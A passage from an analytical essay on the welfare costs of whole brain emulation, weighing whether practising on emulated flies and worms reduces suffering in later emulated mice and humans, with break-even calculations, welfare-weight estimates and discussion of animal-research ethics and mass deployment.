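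Such a model is also hard to check spike by spike. Nolte and colleagues saved the state of the 31,000-neuron network and restarted it twice, changing only the random noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the two runs differed more than half as much as unrelated runs do. When they removed the noise, a single extra spike still made the runs diverge. Developers would therefore have to compare averages and patterns instead of individual spikes, and a small fault could go unnoticed within the normal variation.

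Simulations of the whole mouse cortex have so far tested computing power more than biology. In November 2025, a team led by Rin Kuriyama and Kaaya Akira presented a model with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Fugaku took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the simulation and co-wrote the 2025 state-of-the-field report, told GeekWire that running a model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate. He said this model lacks plasticity, detailed sensory input and the effects of neuromodulators.

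The team built the model from databases of cell types and regional connections rather than from the connectome of one mouse. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* includes a video of the cortex in a resting state, which is little evidence of how the model would respond to a threat or an injury. Each neuron has hundreds of compartments, but according to Neulite, the simulator's web page, the cells are "perisomatic" models, in which only the area around the cell body has active ion channels. The branches therefore cannot produce their own spikes.

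Work on worms and flies could have revealed several of these problems. The worm experiments show that leaving out neuropeptides makes predictions worse. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that early fly models built on inferred connections, as the rat model was, had limited power to predict the activity of specific neurons. Models built on the fly's actual connectome did much better. Modellers therefore know to use measured connections, but they can't do so for the whole mouse cortex until it has been mapped.

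Flies and mammals share only part of the calcium problem. Developers could have learned from a fly model that values measured in a dish can be badly wrong for a living animal, and that a small change can push a network into runaway activity. They could not have learned where that threshold lies in a rat, or which of the rat's synapses are most sensitive to calcium. Even the general lesson requires a simulated fly brain with realistic background activity, and in September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that no one had yet simulated a whole fly brain with all its neurons active at their natural resting rates.

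One problem comes from modelling only part of the brain. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* explains that neurons in a later version of the rat model still lack most of their synapses, because those come from regions outside the model. The developers inject random input to compensate. A model of a complete fly brain would not have this problem, so practising on one would not prepare developers for it. A model of a complete mouse brain would mostly avoid it too, so some problems with today's cortex models may disappear without any practice.

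The amount of adjustment that mammalian models need is still a concern. The mouse motor cortex model in NEURON has just over 10,000 neurons, fewer than a tenth as many as a fly's brain. The developers ran more than 20,000 simulations to build it and obtain the results, as they added features, fixed problems and searched for parameter values that gave realistic firing patterns. Not all of these runs were faulty, and a piece of cortex this small is unlikely to feel anything. But even with mature software and unusually detailed data on the cells, the developers needed thousands of runs, many of them to find values specific to the mouse.

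### Genomes and clones

Biologists have practised on simpler animals before, and the results have varied widely. They published the genome of the worm *C. elegans* in 1998, the fruit fly genome in 2000 and two drafts of the human genome in 2001. The human genome has about three billion DNA letters and is roughly 30 times as long as the worm's, but much of the method carried over. The public human project divided the DNA into mapped pieces and sequenced each one, as the worm researchers had done. The company Celera tested a faster method on the fly and then applied it to humans, using a computer to reassemble the whole genome from random fragments.

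Mammalian DNA was harder to sequence than worm or fly DNA. About half of the human genome is repeated sequences, a much larger share than in either animal, and fragments from different repeats are easy to confuse. Researchers did not finish the last 8% or so until 2022. The gap was serious, but the rest of the sequence was still accurate and useful.

Cloning carried over much less smoothly. Robert Briggs and Thomas King cloned frogs in 1952 by replacing the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of an embryo cell. John Gurdon later raised adult frogs from the intestinal cells of tadpoles. The basic technique also worked in mammals, but very rarely. Ian Wilmut's team in Scotland put nuclei from an adult sheep's udder cells into 277 eggs. Of these, 29 developed into embryos that the team could transfer to surrogate mothers, and Dolly, born in 1996, was the only lamb.

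Some failures in cloned mammals involve imprinting, a system of chemical marks that keeps only the mother's or only the father's copy of certain genes active. Cloning can disturb these marks. Frogs do not have imprinting, so practising on frogs could not have revealed this problem. Biologists discovered imprinting in the 1980s, long before anyone had cloned an adult mammal, partly by moving nuclei between fertilised mouse eggs.

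Cloning is an imperfect test of what practice can achieve, because researchers hadn't finished practising on frogs. Before Dolly, nobody had raised an adult frog from the cell of another adult frog, so some of the sheep failures may have come from unfixed faults that also existed in frogs.

Scanning and tracing a brain is like sequencing a genome. Researchers are reading a structure, the methods are much the same in every species, and a gap in one place leaves the rest of the map intact. Running the emulation is more like cloning an animal, because all the parts have to work together, one missing process can spoil the whole, and some of the processes exist only in mammals. The practice argument is about suffering during runs, so cloning is the closer comparison. Unlike the cloners, developers of emulations can pause a run, inspect every neuron and restart from the same state. This should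 help them find mammal-only faults faster, but only if they can recognise abnormal activity.

### Whether copying requires understanding

Researchers disagree about how much developers need to understand about how a brain works to emulate it. Sandberg and Bostrom expect developers to need little understanding of the whole brain. They argue that knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and how its parts respond to signals is logically separate from knowing why it is organised that way. They accept that functional understanding might help developers collect only the relevant data.

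The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect this to work. The brain evolved to process signals reliably, so the processes that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from everything else going on in a cell. Artificial ears already work without copying every detail of real ones, and Hanson expects the same of artificial brains.

*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, an online essay from 2023, quotes Hanson's argument and disputes it. One of its examples is the mammalian neurons that release oxytocin in bursts when a mother suckles her young, making her milk flow. Researchers knew exactly what these cells did and could reach them unusually easily, but they took decades to build a model in which the bursts emerged from the properties of individual cells. The working model, from 2008, had to include chemicals that the cells release through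 their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.

In another example, an animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new learns to avoid the taste. This learning seems to depend on chemical changes in neurons that begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste and last for three to eight hours. A team that measured how these neurons respond to the previous few seconds of input would be unable to make sense of its data. The essay also describes three-way synapses in the thalamus, in which a dendrite sends signals instead of receiving them, and suggests that the brain may contain many more such oddities. If so, listing all the parts could be as much work as understanding what each circuit does.

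The essay does not oppose scanning and recommends mapping a human connectome as the first step on either view. Its main objection is that when a copy doesn't work, developers who don't know a circuit's purpose can't tell whether the fault is trivial or serious. If they knew the purpose, they could ask which missing part would explain the failure.

The fly models fall between the two positions. Shiu and colleagues predicted the effects of many neurons without understanding the brain as a whole, which supports Sandberg and Bostrom. But they set their model's one free parameter using a neuron whose role in feeding they already knew. Similarly, Lappalainen's team could identify the models in which T4c cells preferred the wrong direction only because earlier experiments had shown which direction those cells prefer. Neither team needed a theory of the whole brain, but both relied on existing knowledge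 of the circuit to judge whether a model was accurate.

This matters for premise 3 because a list of parts carries over poorly. Each type of mammalian neuron with no counterpart in the fly gives developers another chance to leave something out. An understanding of what a kind of circuit does could carry over further, if flies and mice solve the same problem in similar ways, but flies do not produce milk, so they have no equivalent of the function that the oxytocin neurons serve. The same may be true of the circuits that control how a mammal's pain builds up and fades. A developer who didn't know how those circuits normally behave could have a complete map of them and a simulator that had passed every test on flies, and still be unable to tell from an emulated mouse's activity that its pain was failing to stop.

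## What the practice stage itself costs

Even if many fixes carry over from flies to mice, practice could still increase total suffering. If both software and flies can feel, faulty fly runs do harm, and developers may need many of them. Premise 4 is that these runs prevent more harm than they cause. Whether that is true depends on how many fly runs it takes to avoid one mouse run, and on how bad a faulty run is for a fly compared with a mouse.

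### An example with 100 faults

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an emulation method has 100 faults, 60 that appear in both flies and mammals and 40 that appear only in mammals, and that each takes five faulty runs to find. A team that starts with mice needs 500 faulty mouse runs. A team that starts with flies might find 50 of the shared faults in 250 faulty fly runs. It then needs 250 faulty mouse runs to find the 10 shared faults it missed and the 40 mammal-only ones.

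The second team has exchanged 250 mouse runs for 250 fly runs. Let $k$ be the welfare weight, the expected harm of one faulty fly run as a fraction of that of one faulty mouse run. Measured in mouse runs, the first team causes 500 units of harm and the second causes $250 + 250k$. Practice therefore lowers the total if $k$ is below 1. In general, it lowers harm only if

$$k < \frac{\text{mouse runs saved}}{\text{fly runs added}}$$

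A limit of 1 is easy to meet, since few people think a faulty run would be worse for a fly than for a mouse. But developers have little reason to keep the number of fly runs low, because a fly model, unlike a model of the mouse's cortex, doesn't need a supercomputer. If the team therefore used 5,000 fly runs per fault, practice would add 250,000 fly runs to avoid the same 250 mouse runs, and the limit would fall to 1/1,000.

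The limit can also rise. If developers needed 50 runs to find a shared fault in a mouse emulation but only five in a fly emulation, because they had too few mouse recordings to compare the model with, the limit would be 10.

The fewer faults flies share with mice, the fewer faulty mouse runs practice can prevent. If flies could reveal only 10 of the 100 faults, practice would prevent at most 50 of the 500 faulty mouse runs. The limit would stay at 1 if the team used fly runs only on faults that mice share, because the number of fly runs would shrink along with the number of mouse runs prevented. But a team that wants a working fly emulation also has to fix faults that matter only in flies, such as a wrong value for a fly's synapse. Those extra fly runs don't prevent any faulty mouse runs, so they lower the limit.

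| Faults fixed in flies that also affect mice (out of 50) | Mouse runs saved | Limit on $k$ at 5 fly runs per fault | Limit on $k$ at 5,000 fly runs per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 1 | 1/1,000 |
| 25 | 125 | 1/2 | 1/2,000 |
| 10 | 50 | 1/5 | 1/5,000 |

A team could apply the same rule to each new batch of fly runs and stop when most of the faults it found were specific to flies. It might reach that point well before it had emulated a complete fly.

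### Whether flies and worms feel anything

An animal can detect and avoid harm without feeling pain, through an unconscious process called nociception. *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023) uses eight criteria to judge whether an animal also feels pain. Some concern anatomy, such as whether the nerves that detect injury connect to brain regions that combine information from several senses. Others concern behaviour, such as whether the animal tends its wounds or weighs harm against reward, as bumblebees do when they put up with heat to reach sugar water.

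After reviewing more than 300 studies, the team concluded that adult flies and cockroaches meet six of the eight criteria. For example, fruit flies avoid light less when given a drug that reduces anxiety in vertebrates. No adult insect has convincingly failed a test of any criterion, though researchers haven't tested most insects.

Some evidence suggests that insects do not feel pain. Injured honeybees took no more morphine than uninjured ones, and some insects reportedly keep using an injured leg as forcefully as before. Crump and colleagues consider this evidence weak, because insects lack the receptors that morphine acts on and badly wounded soldiers sometimes keep fighting. (The missing receptors also mean that practising on flies could not reveal a fault in an emulated mouse's opioid system.) Still, *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, a review, found no evidence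 that any insects or crustaceans prefer painkillers or local anaesthetics, although it found many other signs consistent with pain in both groups.

The evidence for worms is weaker. In *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response in the nematode* (2023), Tee, Young and colleagues applied an electric current to *C. elegans* as the worms fed. The worms moved two to three times as fast and left their food. They kept moving fast for more than a minute after a five-second shock. Tee's team suggests that this may reflect a form of emotion like fear, because the response persists, varies in strength and seems to be a reaction to something unpleasant. Some internal state must keep the worm moving fast after the current stops, but the worm need not feel it.

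Neuropeptides affect how long the worms keep fleeing. A worm model without them might therefore flee for too long or too briefly, and developers could use it to practise finding a fear-like state that fails to end. Emulated insects might help them practise finding a similar fault in pain. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant* describes ants that become oversensitive in ways that resemble chronic pain in mammals. But these tests would require developers to shock the emulated worms or injure the emulated ants, so the runs most likely to expose faults in pain and fear are also the ones most likely to hurt the small animal.

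The welfare weight therefore varies from run to run. It is probably close to zero for a fly model in which almost all neurons are silent, and much higher for an accurate model that developers are deliberately frightening.

### Putting a number on the welfare weight

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated the "welfare ranges" of 11 farmed species. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states an animal can experience, with the human range set to 1. The researchers searched the scientific literature for evidence of over 90 traits that might indicate how intense an animal's feelings can be, combined the results in several models, and adjusted for the probability that the animal feels anything at all.

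Their median estimate is 0.515 for pigs and 0.013 for black soldier flies. They give no figure for mice or fruit flies, but if pigs stand in for mice and soldier flies for fruit flies, a fly's welfare weight is about 1/40 of a mouse's. If each fault would otherwise take five mouse runs to find, practising on flies would reduce harm as long as it took fewer than about 200 fly runs per fault. At 5,000 fly runs per fault, the flies would suffer as much as mice would in 6,250 faulty runs, while practice would spare mice only 250 such runs.

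This calculation assumes that all runs last equally long and move each animal equally far down its own range. Both assumptions could be badly wrong. If computing costs limited mouse runs to one simulated second while fly runs lasted ten minutes, a weight of 1/40 would become 15, and practice would add to the harm even at five runs per fault. Developers applying the rule should therefore count simulated time as well as runs.

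Medians are also the wrong figures for estimating expected harm, because they don't reflect how bad the harm would be if flies turned out to feel a great deal. Duffy's technical note for the same project, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, gives averages of 0.484 for pigs and 0.044 for black soldier flies, so the fly figure is about 1/11 of the pig figure. Revised averages in the project's later book put it at about 1/6.

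A more basic disagreement is whether a bigger brain can suffer more. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering gives arguments on both sides. A large brain carries out more operations in parallel, and a surgeon could in principle divide it into two separate individuals, which suggests that it should count for more than a small one. On the other hand, the firing of a few pain neurons might be the worst thing in the world to a tiny brain. The essay leaves the question open, but says small brains probably deserve more weight than their neuron counts alone would give them, because small animals use their neurons more efficiently.

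Duffy's average probability of sentience is 45% for fruit flies and 93% for pigs. Using the pig figure for mice, a fly's welfare weight is about 1/2 of a mouse's if all sentient animals count equally. If they count in proportion to their neurons, it is about 1/1,000, since a mouse's brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's. The table assumes that each fault would cause five faulty mouse runs and that every fix carries over to mice.

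| Basis for the comparison | Welfare weight of a fly run | Fly runs per fault at which practice breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| All sentient animals count equally | about 1/2 | 10 |
| Revised averages from the project's book | about 1/6 | 30 |
| Duffy's averages | about 1/11 | 55 |
| Rethink Priorities' medians | about 1/40 | 200 |
| Animals count in proportion to their neurons | about 1/1,000 | 5,000 |

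The true uncertainty is wider than this. Rethink Priorities calls its estimates placeholders, and its 5th-to-95th percentile range is 0 to 0.196 for black soldier flies and 0.005 to 1.031 for pigs. Duffy also counted a trait as absent whenever the evidence was unknown, which lowers the estimates for little-studied animals. Even so, a team that needs five fly runs per fault passes the test on every row of the table, while a team that needs 5,000 fails on every row but the last, where it breaks even. The number of runs matters as much as the weight, and developers can control it.

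Practising on worms probably risks less suffering than practising on flies. Duffy gives an average probability of 6.8% that *C. elegans* is sentient, with a median of only 0.4%. People who worked on the project have since said that its methods are not robust for animals this simple and that 6.8% is probably too high. A team could therefore look for crashes and other crude faults in worm emulations first, and use fly emulations for faults that a worm emulation cannot show.

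### Harm to living flies and worms

Practice also uses living flies and worms, both for recordings and for scans. The earlier formula for the expected saving, $p(S - C)$, multiplies the probability that software can feel by the net suffering that practice prevents in emulations. If $L$ is the extra harm to living animals, the saving becomes

$$p(S - C) - L$$

Harm to a living fly does not depend on whether software can feel, so $L$ is not multiplied by $p$. Someone who doubts that emulations can feel will expect little benefit from practice but should still count all of $L$. $L$ excludes experiments that biologists would have done anyway, which make up much of today's work on worms and flies. Using 50,000 worms a year specifically to build an emulation would count, at whatever weight a living worm deserves.

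### Replacement in animal research

Laboratories already substitute one animal for another to reduce suffering. In 1959, William Russell and Rex Burch proposed three principles for animal experiments: replace animals where possible, reduce the number used, and refine procedures to cause less distress. According to *The 3Rs*, a guide from NC3Rs, the UK's national body for these principles, using fruit flies or nematode worms counts as "partial replacement" because scientists do not currently consider them capable of suffering.

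CCAC's *Replacement Alternatives*, a Canadian guide, allows researchers to replace more sentient animals with ones that appear to have a lower potential for pain, such as *C. elegans*. This comparative standard is closer to the practice argument than the British definition is, because it can still justify the exchange if the smaller animal feels something. The British definition would no longer cover flies if scientists came to think that flies could suffer.

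Neither definition of replacement limits how many small animals may take the place of one large one. The principle of reduction covers that, so a team that followed only the principle of replacement could replace each mouse run with 1,000 fly runs. Crump and colleagues advise against blanket recommendations to replace vertebrates with insects. They also suggest using as few insects as an experiment needs and considering pain relief for invasive procedures.

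*The Interests of Digital Minds* explains that UK researchers need a licence and an assessment of harms and benefits for experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses. The law would not require developers to make this assessment for an emulated fly, because it is not a living animal and flies are neither vertebrates nor cephalopods.

### The objection to using some beings to spare others

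The break-even rule assumes that suffering can be added up across animals. Many critics of animal experiments reject this. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), the philosopher Tom Regan argued that an animal with desires, memories and a sense of its own future has a right not to be treated merely as a means to benefit others. *Sentience and Intrinsic Worth as a Pluralist Foundation for Fundamental Animal Rights* bases such rights on sentience and intrinsic worth. If an emulated fly had such a right, developers could not justify hurting it on the grounds that it would spare mice, however small its welfare weight.

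Researchers who grow cerebral organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue made from stem cells, face a similar choice. Some people worry that complex organoids could suffer. In *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, McKeown (2023) considers two options. Researchers could deliberately create conscious organoids to find out what consciousness requires, then keep all later organoids below that level. Some organoids would suffer now so that fewer suffered overall. Or researchers could carry on with medical work and accept the risk of creating organoids that suffer.

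McKeown rejects the first option, mainly because the later reduction in suffering might never come. For example, research on post-traumatic stress disorder may need tissue that can experience distress, so scientists who knew where suffering began might still have to go past that point. McKeown defends the second option for the sake of patients, but concedes that it puts humans first and could be called speciesist.

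The first option resembles the practice argument, and the same doubt applies, because people may want emulated mice for painful experiments however well the method works. The case for practice is weaker in one respect, since the organoid experiments would show researchers how to avoid creating suffering, while a team can fix many faults in a fly model without learning whether the emulated fly ever felt anything.

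Supporters of practice can reply that the rights objection also applies to starting with mice, since the first emulated mice would suffer so that later mice and people did not. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to use some beings to spare others has a reason to oppose emulating any animal that might suffer, but not to prefer starting with mice. The objection could even favour starting with flies, because Regan thought that normal mammals over a year old clearly had the right he described, and a fly's mind may well be too simple to qualify.

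A further reply is that nobody could live by a rule against risking harm to any creature that might have rights, since driving a car kills insects. But the inconvenience of a moral rule is poor evidence that it is false. The essay on Reducing Suffering points out that people have a vested interest in disregarding small brains, because taking them into account makes life much harder.

Developers can answer part of the objection by practising on emulated flies without hurting them. They could keep a fly in comfortable surroundings, stop a run automatically if the fly's activity began to resemble a seizure, and still find faults in vision, walking or the simulation software. They could not find faults in pain or fear this way, so they would have to either hurt an emulated fly or risk the same faults in an emulated mouse.

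## The objection that mammalian and human runs dominate the total harm

Sparing some emulated mice by practising on flies may count for little if people later run emulated mice by the million, or emulated humans in even greater numbers. This is the dominance objection. It has three premises:

1. Runs of mammals, including humans, will far outnumber runs of small animals, or each will involve much more suffering.
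2. Most of the harm in mammalian runs will come from routine use, not from faults during development.
3. Practising on small animals will not change the harm from routine use.

If all three are true, the order in which developers emulate animals makes little difference to the total.

A separate objection is that practising on flies only postpones the harm, because a team will later need as many faulty mouse runs as it would have without the practice. This would be true only if practice fixed almost nothing that goes wrong in mouse emulations, either because fly and mouse emulations share few faults or because the fixes don't carry over. The evidence from worm and fly models counts against the strongest form of this objection, since simulation software, numerical errors and test procedures all carry over to some extent.

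Someone who makes the dominance objection can accept that practice prevents some faulty mouse runs and still argue that the number is tiny compared with the runs that come later. Whether that is true depends on how many emulated mammals people run, what they do to them, and how often something goes wrong, so better fly models cannot settle the dispute.

### A million routine runs

In the example with 100 faults, a team that starts with mice needs 500 faulty mouse runs and a team that starts with flies needs 250. Leave out the fly runs, and suppose that researchers go on to make a million routine mouse runs. If $h$ is the harm of one routine run as a fraction of the harm of a faulty run, practice reduces the total harm by

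$$\frac{250}{500 + 1{,}000{,}000\,h}$$

If $h$ is 1%, the routine runs cause as much harm as 10,000 faulty runs, and avoiding 250 faulty runs reduces total harm by 2.4%. If $h$ is 0.01%, the routine runs cause as much harm as 100 faulty runs, and avoiding those 250 reduces it by about 42%.

If a faulty run contains an hour of severe pain, an $h$ of 1% means 36 seconds of the same pain in every routine run, and an $h$ of 0.01% means about a third of a second. An emulated mouse in a painkiller trial could easily suffer for longer than 36 seconds, while one learning a maze might not suffer at all. A million pain experiments would therefore support the objection much more than a million maze runs would.

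Even at 2.4%, practice prevents as much suffering as it would if there were no routine runs. A team deciding whether to practise on flies has to compare the harm to the flies with the 250 mouse runs saved. If practice doesn't affect the routine runs, they cause the same harm whatever the team decides, so that harm is no reason to start with mice.

The share does matter to someone with limited time or money. If $h$ is 1%, a rule that reduced the pain in routine experiments by 2.5% would prevent as much suffering as all the practice on flies. The objection is therefore a good reason to pay attention to routine experiments, but it gives little support for ignoring the order in which species are emulated.

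### Whether practice makes routine runs safer

Supporters of practice can also argue that practising on flies first would reduce faults in routine use. Suppose that 2% of routine mouse runs would be faulty if developers had started with mice, but only 1% if they had practised on flies. Over a million runs, practice would prevent 10,000 faulty runs, 40 times as many as it would prevent during development. Over 100 million runs, it would prevent a million. The benefit of practice would therefore grow with the number of routine runs.

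The table shows how much this changes the example. The middle column assumes that no routine run is faulty. The last column assumes that a faulty routine run does as much harm as a faulty run during development.

| Harm of a sound routine run, compared with a faulty run | Harm prevented if practice affects only development | Harm prevented if practice also cuts the routine fault rate from 2% to 1% |
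|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 48% |
| 0.01% | 42% | 50% |

Critics could reply that work on mice would have removed those faults anyway. Drug researchers are unlikely to use a mouse emulation that keeps crashing, so developers would have to fix the crashes before mass use began, whether or not they had practised on flies. The 100-fault example includes this assumption, because the team that starts with mice finds all 100 faults during development. If that is realistic, both teams begin routine use with the same fault rate, and practice saves only the 250 development runs.

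But the rejoinder cancels the benefit only if it is almost completely right. In a million routine runs, cutting the fault rate by 0.025 percentage points, or one run in 4,000, prevents another 250 faulty runs and so doubles the saving. The benefit would shrink to that level only if mouse work closed 97.5% of the gap between the 2% and 1% fault rates. But if success with flies made developers overconfident and they tested their mice less carefully, one extra faulty run in every 4,000 would cancel the original saving.

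Researchers emulating mice are most likely to miss faults that don't disturb the emulation's ordinary behaviour. If a rule for predicting a neuron's behaviour from its structure is wrong, they might not notice the error deep in a mouse's brain, where they can record few of the cells, but might find it in a smaller animal, where they can check the prediction. Crashes are easy to notice in any animal, so practising on smaller ones first probably does little to reduce them in routine use.

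The reply therefore works only if there are faults that tests on mice miss but tests on flies would have caught. The Allen Institute's model of mouse visual cortex shows that faults can survive mammalian testing, since it passed its developers' checks but failed a later comparison. The example doesn't show that practice on flies would remove such faults, because the feedback missing from the model could be found only with mouse data.

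Developers could collect better evidence by recording every fault they discover after accepting a mouse emulation. Where possible, they could then put the same fault into a fly emulation and see whether the standard fly tests detect it. If the tests often detected the faults, practice would have made the routine mouse runs safer. If developers found hardly any faults after acceptance, despite searching thoroughly, the rejoinder would be right.

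Researchers could run a version of this test before anyone emulates a whole mouse. They could insert known errors into models of small pieces of mouse cortex, which are unlikely to feel anything, and count how many the usual mouse tests catch, then insert the same errors into a fly model. Any errors they caught in the fly model but missed in the mouse models would support the reply.

### How many human emulations there might be

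*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) is the best-known forecast of mass use. A company would train one emulated person to do a job and then copy that person a million times. Hanson expects most emulations to be temporary copies, which their owners delete after a short task. He extrapolates from earlier economic eras to groups of about a trillion.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, make a similar argument about conscious software of all kinds. Anyone with spare hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, and businesses can keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it earn enough to pay for it. Digital minds could therefore outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. They also suggest that economic pressure could lead owners to keep replacing obsolete minds with newer ones, which would create enormous numbers of short lives.

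Hanson's forecast assumes that emulations are cheap, but the 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one human emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and occupy the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. The main constraint is memory, because the chips have to store the state of the brain's roughly 170 trillion synapses. According to the essay, all the AI chips likely to exist at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 human emulations at once.

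The forecasts also differ on speed, which affects how much experience fits into an hour of computing. Shulman and Bostrom think humanlike digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than people. The 2026 essay puts the limit for an emulation at about five times human speed with current technology, because the model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond and all the chips have to exchange signals before the next step.

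These figures use today's hardware and prices, but the first human emulation is probably decades away. Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 state-of-the-field report, guesses in a passage quoted in the essay that it might arrive by the late 2040s, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. If the price of computing halved every two years until 2048, an hour of human emulation would then cost about $10 to $40. This is only an illustration, but it shows that a high price in 2026 is weak evidence that human emulations will always be rare.

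Competition from AI is a bigger problem for Hanson's forecast. He assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, leaving a long period of high demand for emulated workers. AI has since advanced much faster than emulation. The 2026 essay concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work, and cheaper chips would not change this because they would make AI cheaper too.

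Shulman and Bostrom's forecast is less vulnerable to this problem, because their digital minds do not have to be copies of brains. But if most of them are not, practising on emulated flies would have little effect on their welfare, and the number of such minds would not support an objection about emulations.

Some people might still want human emulations for reasons other than cheap labour, such as the hope of surviving as software. The online essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* suggests that people could copy themselves to find out how different choices would affect them. An AI system that was not a copy of the person would be a poor substitute. Such demand could produce a large population of emulations, but nobody has a good way to predict its size.

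### Why mice may matter more than humans

A million routine runs is much more realistic for mice than for humans. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse emulation would need only a fairly small cluster of graphics chips, whereas a human emulation would need one close in capability to xAI's Colossus, one of the largest AI supercomputers. If cost is proportional to the number of neurons, an emulated mouse would cost roughly $16 to $65 an hour, based on the 2026 figures. A million one-hour runs would then cost $16 million to $65 million for mice, compared with $20 billion to $80 billion for humans.

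Emulated mice also have a clear use. Live Science reports suggestions that virtual animals could replace living ones in scientific and medical research, and Sandberg has called a perfect emulation "the ideal lab animal". Researchers who wanted to test one drug at many doses could start every run from the same saved mouse, which they cannot do with living animals.

By the same calculation, an emulated fly would cost between 3 and 13 cents an hour, so cost gives no reason to expect mammalian runs to outnumber fly runs. The first premise of the dominance objection therefore has to depend on demand, and medical researchers do have more reason to experiment on mammals. But fly runs could still outnumber mammalian runs if developers used millions of them to tune their methods.

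Reducing costs could also create new faults. The 2026 essay's lowest cost estimate depends partly on deleting the weakest synapses, perhaps 50% to 90% of them, to save memory. Nobody has shown that detailed brain models still work properly after such a cut. If developers made the cut after accepting a mouse emulation, they could introduce a fidelity error into every later run. Trying it on a fly first, and comparing the reduced model with the full one, is one of the clearest ways that practice on flies could make routine mouse runs safer.

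Human runs could still dominate if each one involved far more suffering than a mouse run. Reducing Suffering notes that the brain areas that intensify pleasure are about 1,000 times larger in humans than in rodents (around a cubic centimetre, compared with a cubic millimetre). The site also reports an argument by Robert Wiblin, who imagines a brain that does everything a mouse's brain does and much more. The extra abilities should presumably count for something, but the argument gives no reason to think they multiply suffering by 1,000.

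If a run's suffering and cost both rise in proportion to the number of neurons, a given amount of spending causes as much suffering in emulated mice as in emulated humans. If suffering rises more slowly than cost, the same spending causes more suffering in mice. Human runs would then make up most of the harm only if people spent much more on them, or used them in ways that made them especially unpleasant for the emulation.

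### Harm before and after release

The objection's second premise is that most harm comes from use. The closest thing to a forecast is a survey of 67 researchers, forecasters and other experts. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports their estimates of the share of digital minds' welfare that would come before deployment, during training and safety testing. The median was 10% and the average was 23%. If harm from emulations divided in the same way, and practice on flies halved the part before deployment, total harm would fall by 5% using the median or about 12% using the average.

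Respondents who gave low figures pointed out that training involves a few copies, while companies may deploy a successful system on a huge scale. Others thought that training might contain most of the intense experiences, especially if deployed systems did familiar work and felt little. Similarly, a mouse emulation might suffer while its developers are fixing it and then spend its routine runs in a comfortable cage.

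The survey is only loosely relevant to emulations. The question about deployment assumed that the first digital mind would come from machine learning, and the respondents' median estimate of the chance that a brain simulation would come first was 15%. They also considered only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, which probably rules out mice. And welfare includes happiness, so a system could have only 10% of its welfare but nearly all of its suffering before deployment.

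Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe a fictional case in which development causes vast harm. A company that has already emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys builds a human emulation called Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Despite the earlier practice, Emma needs the equivalent of several million years of trial and error to reach a state like dreaming or psychosis, and about another million to think coherently.

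The company then tests whether Emma will act in humanity's interests. It deceives her about where she is, causes fear or anxiety when she has unwanted thoughts, and exposes her to betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values change. Emma experiences about 10 million years of this, and copies of her experience roughly 10 billion more years before the company releases her without restrictions. Bradley and Saad stress that they are not predicting how a typical emulation will be treated.

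The story's numbers would be impossible on the hardware described in the 2026 essay. Even 5,000 emulations running at five times human speed would take 400 years to get through the first 10 million. The story is set in 2080, when computers may be much faster, but a real company would have a strong incentive to find a cheaper method.

The scenario still shows that suffering can come from something other than early faults or later use. After Emma becomes coherent, the company causes most of her suffering deliberately, in tests of human loyalties and reactions. Practice on flies would not prevent this, because flies do not have those loyalties and reactions. If development went like this, the second premise could be false and the order of species might still make little difference.

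### Whether speaking up would protect human emulations

Unlike an emulated mouse, Emma can tell the company what she wants. This might protect human emulations, because a person in pain could describe it, ask the developers to stop the run and perhaps help them find the fault.

Hanson also thinks that emulated workers need not suffer physical pain, hunger or sickness, even if competition kept their wages close to the cost of their hardware. They would live mostly in virtual reality, where comfort is cheap. Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, explains that Hanson expects little suffering because people could easily control the emulations' surroundings, and even their brains. Oesterheld tentatively expects more regulation than Hanson does, but notes that in some unregulated futures emulations might be unable to refuse being copied.

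The same control over emulated brains could make their reports useless. When Emma objects to something, the company treats the objection as evidence of bad values and changes her until she stops objecting. Eventually, she would tell anyone who asked that she was happy to file taxes. She would be friendly and articulate, but her developers could not rely on what she said to learn whether she was suffering.

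Owners might not need to edit emulations to keep them quiet. The economist Bryan Caplan, replying to Hanson on Econlib (2016), argues that people would copy the most robot-like humans and treat them as slaves. Hanson accepts that slavery is possible but thinks low wages would make it much less profitable. That may discourage some owners, but it would not stop someone who wanted power over an emulation for its own sake.

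A fault could also leave an emulation unable to complain. In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, Sandberg warns that emulations might have rights but be unable to express their wishes. An emulation with damaged language circuits could be in great distress and produce only nonsense. If its pain system were also faulty, the developers might focus on the speech problem and never discover the pain.

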